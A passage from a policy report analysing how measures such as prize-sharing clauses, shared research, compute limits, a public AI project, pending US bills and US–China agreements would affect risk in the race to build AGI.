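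In the earlier case, two teams that know each other's capabilities face a 42% risk of disaster. If they regard donating the whole prize as half as bad as a disaster, the formulas give a risk of 30% when the winner has to donate half of the prize and 9% when it has to donate nine-tenths. Each team's expected payoff also rises, because the added safety is worth more to the teams than the money they give up. On a scale where 1 is a safe victory with no donation, the payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.46 with the larger donation.

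Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, which makes it a conditional commitment. The clause is hard to enforce because a company that wins a prize this large may become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Winners also can't easily donate fame or political influence, and a government that wants a military advantage would gain little from a company's donations.

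Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that corporations develop AGI within a framework set by government, with shareholders from many countries. Foreign investors would profit if the United States won the race, which could make coming second more tolerable for their countries. The proposal would do less to ease rivalry among the companies' managers, who would still want their own company to win.

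### Shared research findings

Gan finds that developers would slow to the pace set by the common rule if each published every capability finding immediately, even though sharing knowledge normally speeds up research.

First, no developer can get ahead, because a discovery brings AI forward by the same amount for all three and so doesn't improve its discoverer's chance of winning the prize.

Second, sharing findings makes each developer weigh the benefit of speed against the hazard in the same proportion as the industry as a whole. A developer that speeds up alone gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the hazard it adds. When all three work from shared findings, one developer's extra research moves the common frontier only a third as much, so it gets a third of the benefit and counts a third of the hazard.

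Gan points out that real releases fall short of this in three ways. They come late, so the publisher keeps a head start. With Gan's numbers, a six-month lead over two equally advanced rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 44%. Developers also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. And foreign rivals can read what domestic developers publish, an effect that Gan's model leaves out.

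DeepSeek's open release of R1, for example, gave other developers a useful technique, but they kept their own secrets and went on competing for a lead.

Immediate publication could also make release, one of the four choices, riskier. If developers shared finished models as well as findings, they would release each model as early as possible, and nobody could withdraw it.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that arranges for developers to share computing power and data. Because sharing speeds up progress, the broker would charge a fee set to cover the added risk of catastrophe. Developers would join because using the broker costs less than negotiating and checking deals themselves, and they would deal honestly to keep access to later deals. The proposal assumes that these savings are large, and the broker would have to start before progress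 becomes too fast.

### Limits on computing power

A limit on chips would restrict what developers can do, but they would still gain by being first. They would have to decide what to give up to stay within the limit.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a limit delays AGI but adds danger when there are few firms, because they cut safety work as well as speed. A regulator would therefore need to know whether developers expect a profit or a loss from racing, since a limit adds danger in the first case and reduces it in the second. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have room to work on safety.

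The delay may also be short. In Gan's calibration, halving the share of compute that goes to capability research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22, because research has diminishing returns to compute and the total stock of compute keeps growing.

Scarcer compute would probably delay some releases and make agents more expensive to run. It would not make a developer more willing to pause, and it could reduce testing, because testing uses the same chips.

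### A public project

A government could build its own AI and put safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this improves outcomes in some circumstances, partly because private developers become more cautious in response. If one competitor is clearly committed to going slowly, the others have less to fear from slowing down too. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea.

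The size of this response is uncertain. In Gan's calibration, even a near-total halt by one of three developers achieves only 27% of what a common rule would. A public project would also add a competitor for chips and researchers.

How a public project affects competition depends largely on the government's aim. A project meant to beat China would bring American developers together but could intensify the race between the two countries. A public project can also be hard to stop. The Manhattan Project continued after its scientists learned that Germany had no serious bomb program.

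A cautious project would control its own tests, releases and pauses, but it would have little influence on how much autonomy private companies give the agents they sell.

### Binding rules and the bills in Congress

A rule that binds every developer removes the fear of slowing down alone, and it can address any of the four choices directly. But it doesn't remove the prize for winning. As Gan notes, a developer that secretly went faster than the rule allowed would still improve its odds, so somebody has to check compliance. A rule about one choice can also make another riskier. In Gan's model, developers race faster when they are required to spend more on safety.

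*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Testing | Release | Autonomy | Slowing down or pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
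| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | By independent organizations, without binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | Only by blocking a model | Only by blocking a model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | By independent organizations | Developers need approval first | Only by withholding approval | Only by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | By government evaluators inside companies, before internal use as well as release | Models must meet government standards | Government can require human oversight | Government can limit the growth of capabilities or of the inputs to development |

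The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the common rule in Gan's model. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses AI systems that do AI research, which companies can use without releasing anything. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. Maloy, one of the sponsors, is the only Republican formally backing any of the three.

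The draft would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Liability would make developers take into account more of the hazard they create, though it wouldn't ease competition. In Gan's model, developers that take into account all the hazard from their own research run a 33% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, while still competing for the prize. Real liability would achieve less, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no working courts.

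Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would start only after 18 months. In Gan's calibration, the whole takeoff period at full speed also lasts 18 months.

### The United States and China

In Gan's calculations, the effect of a common rule depends heavily on how long it may delay AI. A rule that may delay AI by at most a year lowers the risk only to 47%, about as much as halving the importance of arriving first does. A rule with no time limit lowers it to 6%. Amodei would accept a slowdown no longer than the democracies' lead over China. If he is right, most of the benefit of a domestic rule depends on an agreement with China. Gan's model has no foreign rivals, so it can't show how large that benefit would be in practice.

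The US and Chinese governments have put little in writing. When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both governments then published short texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

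The White House and Chinese accounts differ even on what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese version still calls it AI, as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two leaders still disagree about regulation much as they did in September.

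Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the most specific result reported from the talks, but the written statements released afterward don't mention it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

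If both countries kept to this understanding, it would limit autonomy in major military operations but would not affect the other choices. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". Rivals can evidently discuss limits on one dangerous practice without easing competition. The incident channel could help prevent an accident from turning into a conflict, but it gives neither country a reason to test more or release later.

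An agreement to slow down would need much more than this. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the research organization RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. The incentives get worse when the paper adds decisive new weapons and the possibility of a first strike. In such a game, a promise would do little to restrain either country unless the other could check that it was being kept.

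### The options compared

The table gives the most likely effects, although evidence on several of them comes only from models.

| Measure | What it changes | Choices it should make safer | Choices it mostly leaves alone or could make riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer developers | Number of rivals, and how much of its own hazard each developer counts | Pausing, release timing | Autonomy, possibly riskier with two developers |
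| Smaller or shared prize | Loss from coming second | Pausing, testing for hidden dangers | Autonomy, and releases timed to keep customers |
| Full sharing of findings | Any chance of a lead, and the hazard externality | Pausing | Autonomy, and release timing, possibly riskier |
| Limits on computing power | What developers can afford | Release timing | Willingness to pause, and testing, possibly riskier |
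| Cautious public project | How fast developers expect a competitor to go | Testing and pausing, mainly in the project itself | Autonomy of commercial agents |
| Binding rule for all | The cost of being careful alone | Whichever choices it covers | Choices it doesn't cover, possibly riskier |
| US–China agreement to slow down | Fear of losing the national lead | Long pauses | Company release dates, autonomy of commercial agents |

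Only a binding rule that explicitly covers autonomy is likely to do much to limit the autonomy of commercial agents. The other measures reduce the reward for beating a rival, but customers would still pay for agents that need less supervision.
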